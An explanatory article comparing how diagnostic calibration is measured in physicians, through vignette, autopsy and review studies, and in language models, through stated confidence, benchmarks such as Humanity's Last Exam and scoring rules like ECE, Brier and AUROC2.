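# Measuring AI metacognition with methods built for physician diagnostic calibration

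## What does it mean for a doctor or a model to be well calibrated?

Calibration is how closely someone's confidence in their answers matches how often those answers are right. A physician who says "80% sure" of each of a hundred diagnoses and gets eighty right is well calibrated at that confidence level. Calibration is part of metacognition, which is judging and managing one's own thinking. For decades, researchers have measured calibration in physicians by giving them written patient cases, called vignettes, and asking for a diagnosis and how confident they are in it. Developers and independent testers now test language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in much the same way, usually with a simpler study design.

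In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two days of breathlessness, with a sharp chest pain that worsens when she breathes in. Her left calf is swollen, and she took a long flight four days ago. A physician reads this description and writes "pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, and adds "80% sure". A language model, given the same text, gives the same diagnosis with 95% confidence. A CT scan then shows the clot. Pulmonary embolism is therefore the reference diagnosis, the answer researchers use to mark responses, and both responses are right.

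It takes many answers, not one case, to tell which of the two is better calibrated. The 95% was closer to the truth this time, but a model that attaches 95% to every answer would have looked just as good.

Suppose a physician and a model each diagnose a hundred vignettes. The physician states 90% confidence on fifty of them and is right on 45, and states 50% confidence on the other fifty and is right on 25. The model states 95% confidence on all hundred and is right on 80. The model is the better diagnostician, with 80 right answers to the physician's 70, but it is overconfident, while the physician is well calibrated.

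The physician is perfectly calibrated because the share of right answers matches the stated confidence at every level. The model is overconfident because its stated confidence is 95% but it is right 80% of the time. Metacognitive bias is average confidence minus the share of right answers, which is plus fifteen points for the model and zero for the physician. Someone can have zero bias and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a person who says 90% on fifty cases and gets 30 right, then says 50% on fifty more and gets 40 right, has an average confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time. The bias is zero, but the person was overconfident on the first fifty cases and underconfident on the second fifty, and was right more often when less confident.

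Metacognitive sensitivity, by contrast, is how well confidence separates one's own right answers from one's wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. The physician has a good deal of it, since 25 of the physician's 30 errors were in cases marked 50%. The model has none, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Lowering that confidence from 95% to 80% on every answer would make the model's calibration perfect and its bias zero without adding any sensitivity.

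This matters when people act on the confidence numbers. Suppose a hospital has time for a senior colleague to recheck fifty of the hundred cases, and the colleague catches every error in them. Rechecking the physician's fifty least confident cases removes 25 of the 30 errors and leaves 5. The model's confidence numbers don't help the hospital choose which cases to recheck, so it picks fifty at random. That removes 10 of the model's 20 errors on average and leaves 10, twice as many as the physician has left, even though the model made fewer errors to begin with.

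### Why medicine took up the question

Calibration matters in medicine mainly because of diagnostic error. Diagnoses can be wrong, late or missed entirely, and reviews of such cases have often found that the physician settled on a first answer and stopped looking. Physicians stop looking because they are confident. One who is sure of a pulmonary embolism starts treatment, while one who has doubts orders another test or calls a colleague. If the confidence is misplaced, nothing in the ordinary course of the work prompts a second look.

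Physicians also have trouble learning how confident to be, because they often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. An emergency physician admits a patient, and another team takes over when the shift ends. If the diagnosis was wrong, the patient may recover anyway or go to a different hospital, and both outcomes look like success to the first physician. Physicians can therefore practice for years without learning much about how often they are right when they feel 80% sure.

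Vignettes avoid this problem. The researcher gives many physicians the same case and fixes the reference diagnosis in advance, so each answer can be scored as right or wrong. In these experiments, physicians' confidence was often only weakly related to their accuracy.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers set the program's internal numbers by training it on a very large amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to contain a single quantity that corresponds to how sure it is of a diagnosis. Testers can instead look for its confidence in three places.

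A model's stated confidence is the closest match to the confidence estimates physicians give. A researcher prompts the model for a diagnosis and a confidence number, and the model produces both as text. This method works with any model, and anyone can read the result. The drawback is that the number may depend as much on training text in which people say "95% sure" as on anything about the case.

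Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer while producing it. For the woman with the swollen calf, the model might have given 0.9 to "pulmonary" as the start of its diagnosis. This number comes directly from the computation, without asking the model. But it applies to a particular wording, so the probability of a single diagnosis is split among "pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung". Many current models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and once that reasoning has named a diagnosis, the next words are close to certain, whether or not the reasoning was good. Users of many commercial models also can't see these probabilities.

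To measure answer consistency, the tester asks a model the same question repeatedly and counts how often it gives the same answer. If it answers "pulmonary embolism" in nine of ten runs, its consistency is 90%. This measure can mislead because a model with a firm misconception will repeat it.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) examined how often that happens in a small experiment in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 a hundred general-knowledge questions and dropped one whose reference answer was in dispute. They then compared the stated confidence in each answer with the agreement of three further runs. Stated confidence was a much better guide to whether an answer was right. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time, counting ties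 as half. For agreement between runs, this was under 80%. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and all three reruns repeated four of them. Sonnet 5 made eight errors, and all three reruns repeated two of them.

There were very few errors, and the questions were trivia rather than diagnoses, so the ranking of methods may well not hold elsewhere. The experiment is more convincing as evidence for a narrower point, that two measures of one model's confidence can indicate different biases. Meyer and colleagues also showed DeepSeek Flash its own answers in a second call and asked for the probability that each was true. Its average estimate was 78%, but 91% of the answers were right. The model was clearly underconfident by this measure, although the confidence it first stated had been close to its accuracy. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure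 of confidence the tester used.

### How testers measure model calibration now

To measure calibration, testers usually ask the model a fixed set of questions with known answers and have it give one answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 for each. They mark the answers, group them by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. They then average the gaps into a single calibration error, where zero is ideal.

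The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the data company Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed questions. About 41% of the questions are mathematics and 11% are biology or medicine, so the exam is very different from a test of diagnosis. A second language model compares each response with the reference answer. The published calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count more.

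When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, the models tested on it answered less than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026, the most accurate entry on the leaderboard answered 54.8% correctly, with a calibration error of 39 points, and the runner-up answered 46.5% correctly, with an error of 20. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives named figures for some slightly older models, reproduced from Scale's results as of May 1, 2026.

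Much of the drop in calibration error from 80 to 39 comes from higher accuracy rather than better self-knowledge. A model that gave 100% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of about 100 minus its accuracy, so a model that gets more answers right has less room to be overconfident. The last column of the table gives 100 minus accuracy for comparison.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
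|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate entry, autumn 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | about 45 |
| Second entry, autumn 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | about 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4 | 51 | about 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3 | 38 | about 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6 | 50 | about 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2 | 47 | about 64 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did barely better than a program that prints "100%" after every answer. The leader of autumn 2026 did only a little better than that, despite its lower raw error. The runner-up was the exception. Its accuracy was almost identical to Gemini's, but its calibration error was less than half as large, which suggests that these systems need not be poorly calibrated on very hard questions.

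Other testers measure abstention, or whether the model declines to answer, rather than using a confidence number. Physicians do something similar when they refer a patient to another doctor. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines. Scores range from minus 100 to 100. On the October 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

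Claude Fable 5.1 nevertheless had the most right answers, at 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or was partly right on only about 10%. Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got roughly 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or was partly right on the rest. Fable 5.1's rate, calculated from the figures above, was near 70%.

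One model answers more questions correctly, and the other declines more often. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one, and in diagnosis it will often be far more than that. A low rate of wrong answers does not prove good metacognition, however, because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the list, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, since its net score is not in the top three. Abstention figures combine how well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how uncertain it must be before it declines.

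A model's willingness to answer can change from one release to the next. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives both more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. Since the extra answers were wrong about as often as they were right, the model seems to have become more willing to answer, but little or no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

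Scoring may explain part of the pattern. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argued in September 2025 that standard training and evaluation reward confident guessing over admitting uncertainty. Similarly, on a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can raise a student's score but never lower it. Humanity's Last Exam publishes calibration errors and urges readers to take them seriously, but it ranks models by accuracy, which penalizes a wrong guess no more than a blank answer.

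### What a fixed question set leaves out

The choice of questions affects how well calibrated a model looks. A question could enter Humanity's Last Exam only if several leading models of the time failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple choice. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed. A set built from questions that models failed will make similar models look overconfident, even if they are well calibrated on ordinary questions. In the trivia experiment, the calibration error of the first stated numbers was about 3 points for DeepSeek Flash and 5 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with errors of 20 to 50 on the exam. The two tests used different models and slightly different formulas, so the comparison is loose, but the choice of questions surely explains much of a difference that large.

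Faulty reference answers also distort measured calibration, because a confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding. Meyer and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. Checking every supposed error by hand and dropping the disputed question raised DeepSeek Flash's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%, with no change to the model.

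A well-calibrated doctor or model should also adjust its confidence as evidence comes in. An exam question gives the model all the evidence at once and asks for one answer, whereas a doctor learns about a patient in stages. Breathlessness and chest pain alone fit many conditions. A swollen calf should raise confidence in a clot, and a normal ultrasound of the leg should lower it somewhat. We can't tell from a single number at the end whether confidence changed with these findings, because the number could be right even if it was fixed at the first line of the case and never revised.

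The routine also doesn't measure whether confidence guides action. If a physician states 50% confidence in a diagnosis but treats it as certain, the calibration score is irrelevant. Abstention tests partly address this, as does HiL-Bench, a test on Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* of whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) recognise that information is missing and ask for it. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. But a high score alone doesn't establish that a model asks when its stated confidence is low. A hospital would want to know that before using stated confidence to decide which cases go to a human.

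It is hard to tell from a leaderboard whether calibration can be taught. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two models had significantly lower calibration errors on the exam than earlier ones. But a new release differs from the old one in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Medical researchers test whether calibration can be taught more directly, by having physicians diagnose a set of cases, telling some of them how they did, and measuring everyone's confidence again on new cases.

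## What have studies of physicians' confidence found?

One vignette experiment found a large mismatch between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. Meyer, Payne and Meeks (2013), in *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests*, recruited 118 general internists across the United States through an online physician community. (These researchers are a separate group from the Meyer and colleagues who tested DeepSeek Flash on trivia.) Each internist worked through four written cases, two easier and two harder.

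The internists received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and the definitive test. After each stage they wrote down one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence in them from 0 to 10. Just before the definitive test, they also listed anything else they wanted, such as more tests, a second opinion, an informal conversation with a colleague, a referral, or something to read.

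CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, describes two of the patients in an interview with two of the researchers. In an easier case, a 60-year-old man had had cramps in his lower abdomen for three weeks. He had also lost weight, was anemic, and had hidden blood in his stool. These findings suggest a bowel problem, with cancer among the most likely causes. In a harder case, a 68-year-old man had fever, fatigue, aching joints and pain when he raised his arms to shoulder height, but no swelling. Many infections and rheumatic diseases begin with these symptoms.

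The internists got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones.

| | Right diagnoses | Average confidence | Gap if 10 means 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 55.3% | 7.2 out of 10 | about +17 points |
| Harder cases | 5.8% | 6.4 out of 10 | about +58 points |

The 17 and the 58 in the last column are rough, because a rating of 7 out of 10 isn't a 70% probability. One physician may use 5 to mean a 50% chance and another to mean "reasonably sure". The internists could also rate up to three rival diagnoses, and the ratings didn't have to add up to 10.

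Comparing the two rows is much safer, since the same people used the same scale for both. From the easier row to the harder one, accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points and confidence by less than one point out of ten. These internists would be well calibrated only if 7.2 meant slightly better than even odds of being right and 6.4 meant almost no chance, and hardly anyone uses a ten-point scale that way. However, the harder row is based on only two vignettes, which nearly everyone failed, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from the choice of cases.

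Higher confidence was associated with fewer requests for further tests. The internists asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, but according to the CRICO interview they mostly didn't ask for more tests or consultations. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, told CRICO that physicians failed to seek help when they most needed it.

An editorial by Meyer and Singh (2016), *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis*, gives two more results from the same data. The internists tended to keep their diagnosis and stay overconfident as new information came in. Those who worked in academic settings were better calibrated than those who didn't. Meyer and Singh suggest that teaching makes physicians examine their own reasoning, or that academic hospitals return specialists' findings faster, but call both explanations conjecture. Age, ethnicity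 and region had no relation to accuracy or confidence.

*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) found a similar pattern. On the easiest of seven cases, about 70% of participants were right and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On the hardest, 35% were right and average confidence was 6.3. Average confidence was slightly lower than that, at 6.1, on a case that more than half of participants got right.

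### What the 77 studies measured

In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung identified 77 quantitative studies in which clinicians or medical students reported their confidence while making a diagnosis. Their database search in February 2024 returned 3,332 articles, of which 48 qualified, and they found the other 29 through the citations of those 48. Of the 77 studies, 35 had appeared since 2019.

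Only 33 of the 77 studies analysed calibration, or how well confidence matched accuracy. Another 24 measured both confidence and accuracy but did not analyse the match. The other 20 did not measure accuracy, mostly because they dealt with situations where nobody had yet established the true diagnosis, such as real patients in the middle of their care.

Even those 33 used different measures, and some used several. Thirteen subtracted accuracy from confidence, which gives metacognitive bias. Eleven compared clinicians' confidence in their right answers with their confidence in wrong ones, a simple form of metacognitive sensitivity. Thirteen correlated confidence with accuracy, sometimes within one person's cases and sometimes across people. A correlation across people shows only whether more confident doctors are also more accurate, which could be true even if no doctor could tell which of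 their own diagnoses were wrong.

Of the 77 studies, 44 used text vignettes, 18 used images such as X-rays or heart tracings, 13 used questionnaires during real care, and only two used realistic simulations. The reliance on paper may matter, because nurses in one comparison were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Only five studies recorded confidence before the final diagnosis. The staged design of Meyer and colleagues is therefore unusual, and most of this literature does not show how confidence changes as a case unfolds.

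A review by Aiyer and colleagues concluded that clinicians' confidence was often poorly matched to their accuracy, whatever their experience. Some studies found overconfidence and others underconfidence. The review didn't grade the studies for quality, so counting how many found each result would give careful and sloppy experiments equal weight and shouldn't be used to decide between them.

The model based on this tally may be more useful than the tally itself. In the model, accuracy and confidence have partly separate causes. Accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers and interprets, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the amount of information. Busy shifts, interruptions and time pressure also lower confidence. When a factor changes only accuracy or only confidence, it creates a gap between the two.

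The model predicts that a physician would be more confident in diagnosing the woman with the swollen calf, but no more likely to be right, if her file also contained two pages about her childhood illnesses and her diet. Experiments support this part of the model fairly directly. In one, clinicians became more confident when they received extra patient information of no diagnostic value. In another, they were more confident when they received all the information at once than when they had to gather it themselves.

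The model's link between experience and confidence has weaker support, and it seems best to treat it as a hypothesis. If years of practice mainly raised confidence, calibration should get worse with seniority, or at least not improve. But one of the studies behind the model found that medical students' calibration improved with years of education, though not with their medical knowledge. In some other studies in the review, experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence, while others found no benefit from experience.

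### When physicians doubted right answers

An older and larger vignette experiment gives evidence against overconfidence. In *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) wrote two- to four-page descriptions of 36 difficult cases with definitive diagnoses. At three academic medical centers, 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists each diagnosed nine of the cases. An answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere in the participant's list of possibilities.

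Participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 4, how likely they would be to seek help with the case. The researchers took a low likelihood as confidence, rather than asking for a confidence rating directly. They then checked how often confidence matched correctness, meaning that the participant was either confident and right or doubtful and wrong.

*You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005), a Today's Hospitalist report based partly on an interview with Friedman, gives the share of cases that participants diagnosed correctly as 40% overall, 44% for residents and 50% for faculty. Since the groups were the same size, the students must have been right in about 26%. Confidence and correctness were aligned in 78% of cases for students, 63% for residents and 64% for faculty. Of the misaligned cases, 25% were overconfident for students, 41% for residents and 36% for faculty. From these figures, we can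 work out roughly how often each group was confident when right and when wrong.

| | Right | Confident | Right when confident | Right when doubtful | Confident but wrong (of all cases) | Doubtful but right (of all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 26% | 15% | 63% | 19% | 6% | 17% |
| Residents | 44% | 37% | 59% | 35% | 15% | 22% |
| Faculty | 50% | 40% | 68% | 38% | 13% | 23% |

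Faculty internists were right about two-thirds of the time when they felt they didn't need help and nearly 40% of the time when they wanted it. Their confidence was somewhat informative, but a hospital that rechecked only the cases they doubted would miss about a quarter of their errors.

Friedman and colleagues also expressed this as kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.285 for faculty, 0.227 for residents and 0.349 for students.

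The students' 78% alignment is less impressive given how rarely they were right. A student who doubted every answer would have been aligned in 74% of cases without any insight into individual ones. Friedman's explanation was that the cases were too hard for the students and that they knew it. This self-knowledge is useful, but it concerns their general level rather than individual answers.

In all three groups, people doubted right answers more often than they trusted wrong ones. This seems to contradict the 2013 experiment, which also used hard cases, but much of the difference could come from the methods. A careful physician who is 80% sure of a dangerous diagnosis may still want a specialist's opinion, and Friedman's method would record that as underconfidence if the diagnosis proved right. The method also counts a case as correct if the right diagnosis is anywhere on the physician's list,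 which raises accuracy and so makes physicians look more underconfident. The 2013 experiment's 0-to-10 rating of each diagnosis has neither feature.

Results like these also get simplified when other papers cite them. Aiyer and colleagues cite an earlier report of Friedman's experiment as an example of overconfidence, although most of the misjudged cases showed underconfidence.

### Confidence about real patients

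Physicians judging a vignette face no consequences, so their confidence may differ in a clinic. In 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians who were treating outpatients for possible pneumonia. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (reprinted 2009) reports that the physicians overestimated the probability that a patient had pneumonia. But they were sensitive to how informative the presence or absence of each symptom was relative to the others. They also appeared to correctly use the base rate, meaning how common pneumonia was among such patients.

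The physicians' estimates were too high, but the physicians seem to have weighed the evidence sensibly, so the estimates could still have been good for deciding whom to examine first. Lowering all the estimates with a single correction might have fixed much of the problem.

The error also may not have been overconfidence. A physician who puts the chance of pneumonia at 40% is estimating how likely the disease is, without claiming to have made a correct diagnosis. Missing a pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary chest X-ray, so a physician might lean toward a high estimate out of caution. A related report, Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that physicians ordered X-rays and diagnosed pneumonia more often when their estimate was higher. Most seemed to have a cutoff above which they acted as though the patient had the disease, but the cutoff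 varied widely among physicians.

Residents did well in another study of real cases, *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*. Across 55 hospital cases, the final diagnosis was among the first suspicions 87% of the time, and the residents marked two thirds of those diagnoses "practically certain". Their final diagnosis agreed with the senior physician's in 51 of the 55 cases. That agreement makes their high confidence look reasonable, but the resident and the senior physician may have made the same mistake. Ordinary patients may also be much easier to diagnose than those in vignettes.

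### Certainty checked at autopsy

An autopsy is a more independent check on a diagnosis. In the cleanest series, Britton compared diagnoses before and after autopsy for 400 consecutive deaths in a department of internal medicine. Pathologists examined 383 of the dead (96%), so there was little room to select interesting cases. Autopsy confirmed the clinicians' main cause of death in 57% of cases and showed it to be wrong in 30%; in the other 13%, the clinicians had not reached a definite diagnosis. They made fewer errors when they were "fairly certain" than when they considered a diagnosis only probable. But even among patients under 70 with a fairly certain diagnosis, 15% of the diagnoses were wrong.

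Cameron and colleagues found much the same when they compared certified causes of death with autopsy findings. Autopsy confirmed the main cause in 61% of cases, and more often when the clinician had been more confident. About a quarter of the "fairly certain" diagnoses were still wrong. How bad that is depends on what clinicians meant by "fairly certain", which could plausibly mean 75% sure.

Results were bleaker in intensive care. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, reviewed the records of 126 patients who had an autopsy, out of 270 who died in one unit over two years. They sorted the diagnoses into complete certainty, minor uncertainty and major uncertainty, and counted the autopsies that revealed a fatal but potentially treatable condition the clinicians had missed. The rates were 8.7%, 10.0% and 10.5% respectively,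 so clinicians missed such conditions almost as often when they were completely certain as when they had major uncertainty.

But there were only 12 such errors, too few when split three ways to rule out a moderate link between certainty and accuracy. The question was also different from Britton's. A physician can be rightly certain that a patient has pneumonia and still miss the clot in the lung that kills him. Certainty about the main diagnosis may be a fair guide to whether that diagnosis is right but a poor guide to what else is wrong with the patient. That would reconcile the three studies.

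Clinicians also seem poor at predicting which autopsies will reveal a diagnostic error. *Autopsy Revelation*, a commentary from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, cites prospective studies in which they had little or no ability to do so. It also reports that the autopsy rate has only a modest effect on the error rate. If clinicians could tell which diagnoses were doubtful, hospitals that performed few autopsies would perform them mainly on those cases, and would find errors in a much larger share of them than hospitals that autopsied nearly everyone.

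All of these figures come from patients who died. Someone whose pneumonia was correctly diagnosed and cured isn't autopsied, so autopsies can't give the error rate for patients in general.

### Are trainees underconfident?

Underconfidence gets less attention than overconfidence, partly because its harm is easier to overlook. Meyer and Singh point out that an underconfident physician may order needless tests and referrals. Friedman adds that advice can lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis. Aiyer and colleagues found that underconfidence was reported mainly in trainees.

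*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026) surveyed anaesthesiology residents nationwide. They answered 80.9% of 13 items correctly but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident, a bias of about minus 17 points. Their confidence was still informative, since they were right on 90.8% of the answers they were confident about and 63.3% of the others. Although the residents were underconfident on average, about half of them gave at least one wrong answer with confidence, and some of these errors were on points that matter for safety.

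The score of minus 17 points needs careful interpretation because the residents could only mark an answer as confident or not. A resident who feels 80% sure of every answer and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but would score minus 80 points if they reserved "confident" for answers they were at least 90% sure of. Friedman's division into confident and doubtful cases has the same weakness. The residents' questions were also about rules and procedures, which can be learned from a guideline, whereas a diagnosis has to be worked out for each patient.

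In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (2026), participants matched skin images to diagnoses and rated their certainty from 33% to 100%. Medical students were less accurate than both residents and board-certified dermatologists. They were also less confident than the dermatologists, but the gap in confidence was smaller than the gap in accuracy, and the students were the most overconfident group. Unlike Friedman's students, who had recognised that the cases were beyond them, these students apparently recognised this only in part.

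The results conflict, and experience level alone doesn't explain why. Trainees were underconfident on long written cases and on brain-death rules, but overconfident on skin images. Some of the conflict must come from differences in difficulty and in what the researchers asked. A plain confidence rating can also be ambiguous. In a January 2026 article, Sloane reported that physicians could be highly confident in their diagnostic approach while quite unsure of the final diagnosis, so a physician who rates their confidence as 7 may partly mean that the right tests are under way.

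There is wider agreement that physicians tend to be more confident when they are right. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), internal medicine residents were more confident in correct diagnoses than in incorrect ones by 0.89 standard deviations, a large difference by the usual standards in psychology. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, gave 52 physicians 60 short headache cases and found them overconfident but fairly good at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones.

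## How should confidence be scored?

Suppose two language models diagnose the same 100 cases, and each gets 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 95% confidence for 70 answers, 60 of which are right, and 75% for the other 30, 10 of which are right. Which model has the better confidence ratings depends on which of four common scores we use.

A does better than B on metacognitive bias. A's average confidence equals its accuracy, so its bias is zero. B's average confidence is 89%, which gives it a bias of +19 points.

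Expected calibration error, or ECE, also favours A. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups counting more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_k - \text{acc}_k\right|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$, $N$ is the number of all answers, and $\text{conf}_k$ and $\text{acc}_k$ are the group's average confidence and share of right answers. When B says 95% it is right on 60 of 70 answers, or 85.7%, a gap of 9.3 points. When it says 75% it is right on 10 of 30, a gap of 41.7 points. The weighted average is 0.19. A has a single group with no gap, so its ECE is 0. (The formula behind the Humanity's Last Exam figures would give B 0.24.)

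ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers. Suppose someone is 30 points overconfident on fifty cases and 30 points underconfident on another fifty. Their ECE is 0.30 if the tester groups the two sets separately, but 0 if all hundred answers go into one group, because the errors cancel.

B scores higher than A on AUROC2, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. B's 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 of them (95% against 75%), the two are tied in 800, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 100. B's AUROC2 is therefore (1,200 + 400) / 2,100, or 0.76. For A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC2 is 0.50, no better than chance.

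The Brier score rates them almost equal. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $f_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A scores 0.210 and B scores 0.2105. Most of B's total comes from its thirty errors, because a wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the total and a right one adds only 0.0025.

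| | Model A | Model B | Model B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Bias | 0 | +19 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| AUROC2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.2105 | 0.152 |

The near-tie hides two large differences that cancel. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out a standard way of splitting the Brier score into outcome variance, calibration and resolution:

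$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{outcome variance}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\text{conf}_k-\text{acc}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\text{acc}_k-\bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is overall accuracy. Outcome variance is 0.210 for both models, because both are right 70% of the time. A has nothing to add or subtract. B pays a calibration penalty of 0.058 for its overconfidence and earns back almost exactly the same amount in resolution, because its 95% answers really are right far more often than its 75% answers.

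A hospital can easily remove B's calibration penalty by replacing its "95%" with 86% and its "75%" with 33%, the true hit rates. This lowers B's Brier score to 0.152. In practice the hospital would have to estimate the hit rates from one set of cases and apply them to another, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller. The same correction can't help A, because it always gives 70%, which is already the best single number it could give. B is clearly more useful, since its 30 least confident answers contain 20 of its 30 errors.

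Comparing Brier scores between models of different accuracy is also risky. A model that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer scores 0.048, far better than B even after rescaling. It scores better because its outcomes vary less, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Separating insight from skill

A and B were equally accurate, so comparing their AUROC2 was fair. When accuracy differs, AUROC2 has a problem similar to the Brier score's, but harder to see.

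Higher skill raises metacognitive sensitivity even if the person is no better at self-assessment. Fleming and Lau explain why with an extreme case. Someone who chooses between two options at random is right half the time, but only by luck. Nothing distinguishes the lucky answers from the errors, so even perfect self-knowledge couldn't make the person more confident in the right ones. A more skilled person has more evidence behind each answer and can use it to tell which answers are shaky.

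Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory, which they developed for experiments where people detected faint signals or told two kinds of stimulus apart. Lakhlifi and colleagues designed their headache experiment to apply it to physicians. Each of their 60 vignettes described a patient with a sudden headache not caused by injury. Half contained at least one "red flag", such as fever, a stiff neck or a very abrupt onset, and official guidelines said those patients needed investigation within 24 hours. The others could wait days or weeks. The 52 physicians, all practising in France, chose "urgent" or "non-urgent" for each patient and then marked their confidence on an unnumbered scale. The scale ran from a random decision, recorded as 50%, to complete certainty, recorded as 100%.

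The theory assumes that each vignette leaves the physician with an impression of urgency, which we can picture as a point on a line. Impressions of non-urgent cases form a bell curve, and impressions of urgent cases form a second, overlapping bell curve with a higher centre. The physician says "urgent" whenever the impression lies above some cutoff. Skill, written d', is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations.

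Nobody can observe the impressions, but the distance follows from two rates:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The physician's hit rate is the share of urgent cases they call urgent, and their false alarm rate is the share of non-urgent cases they call urgent. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, and $z(0.84)$ is about 1 because 84% of the curve lies below one standard deviation above its centre. On average, the physicians called 21.6 of the 30 urgent cases urgent (72%) and 4.5 of the 30 non-urgent ones (15%). Since $z(0.72)$ is 0.58 and $z(0.15)$ is −1.04, the difference between them, d', is about 1.62. Lakhlifi and colleagues calculated d' for each physician and then averaged, which gives 1.77.

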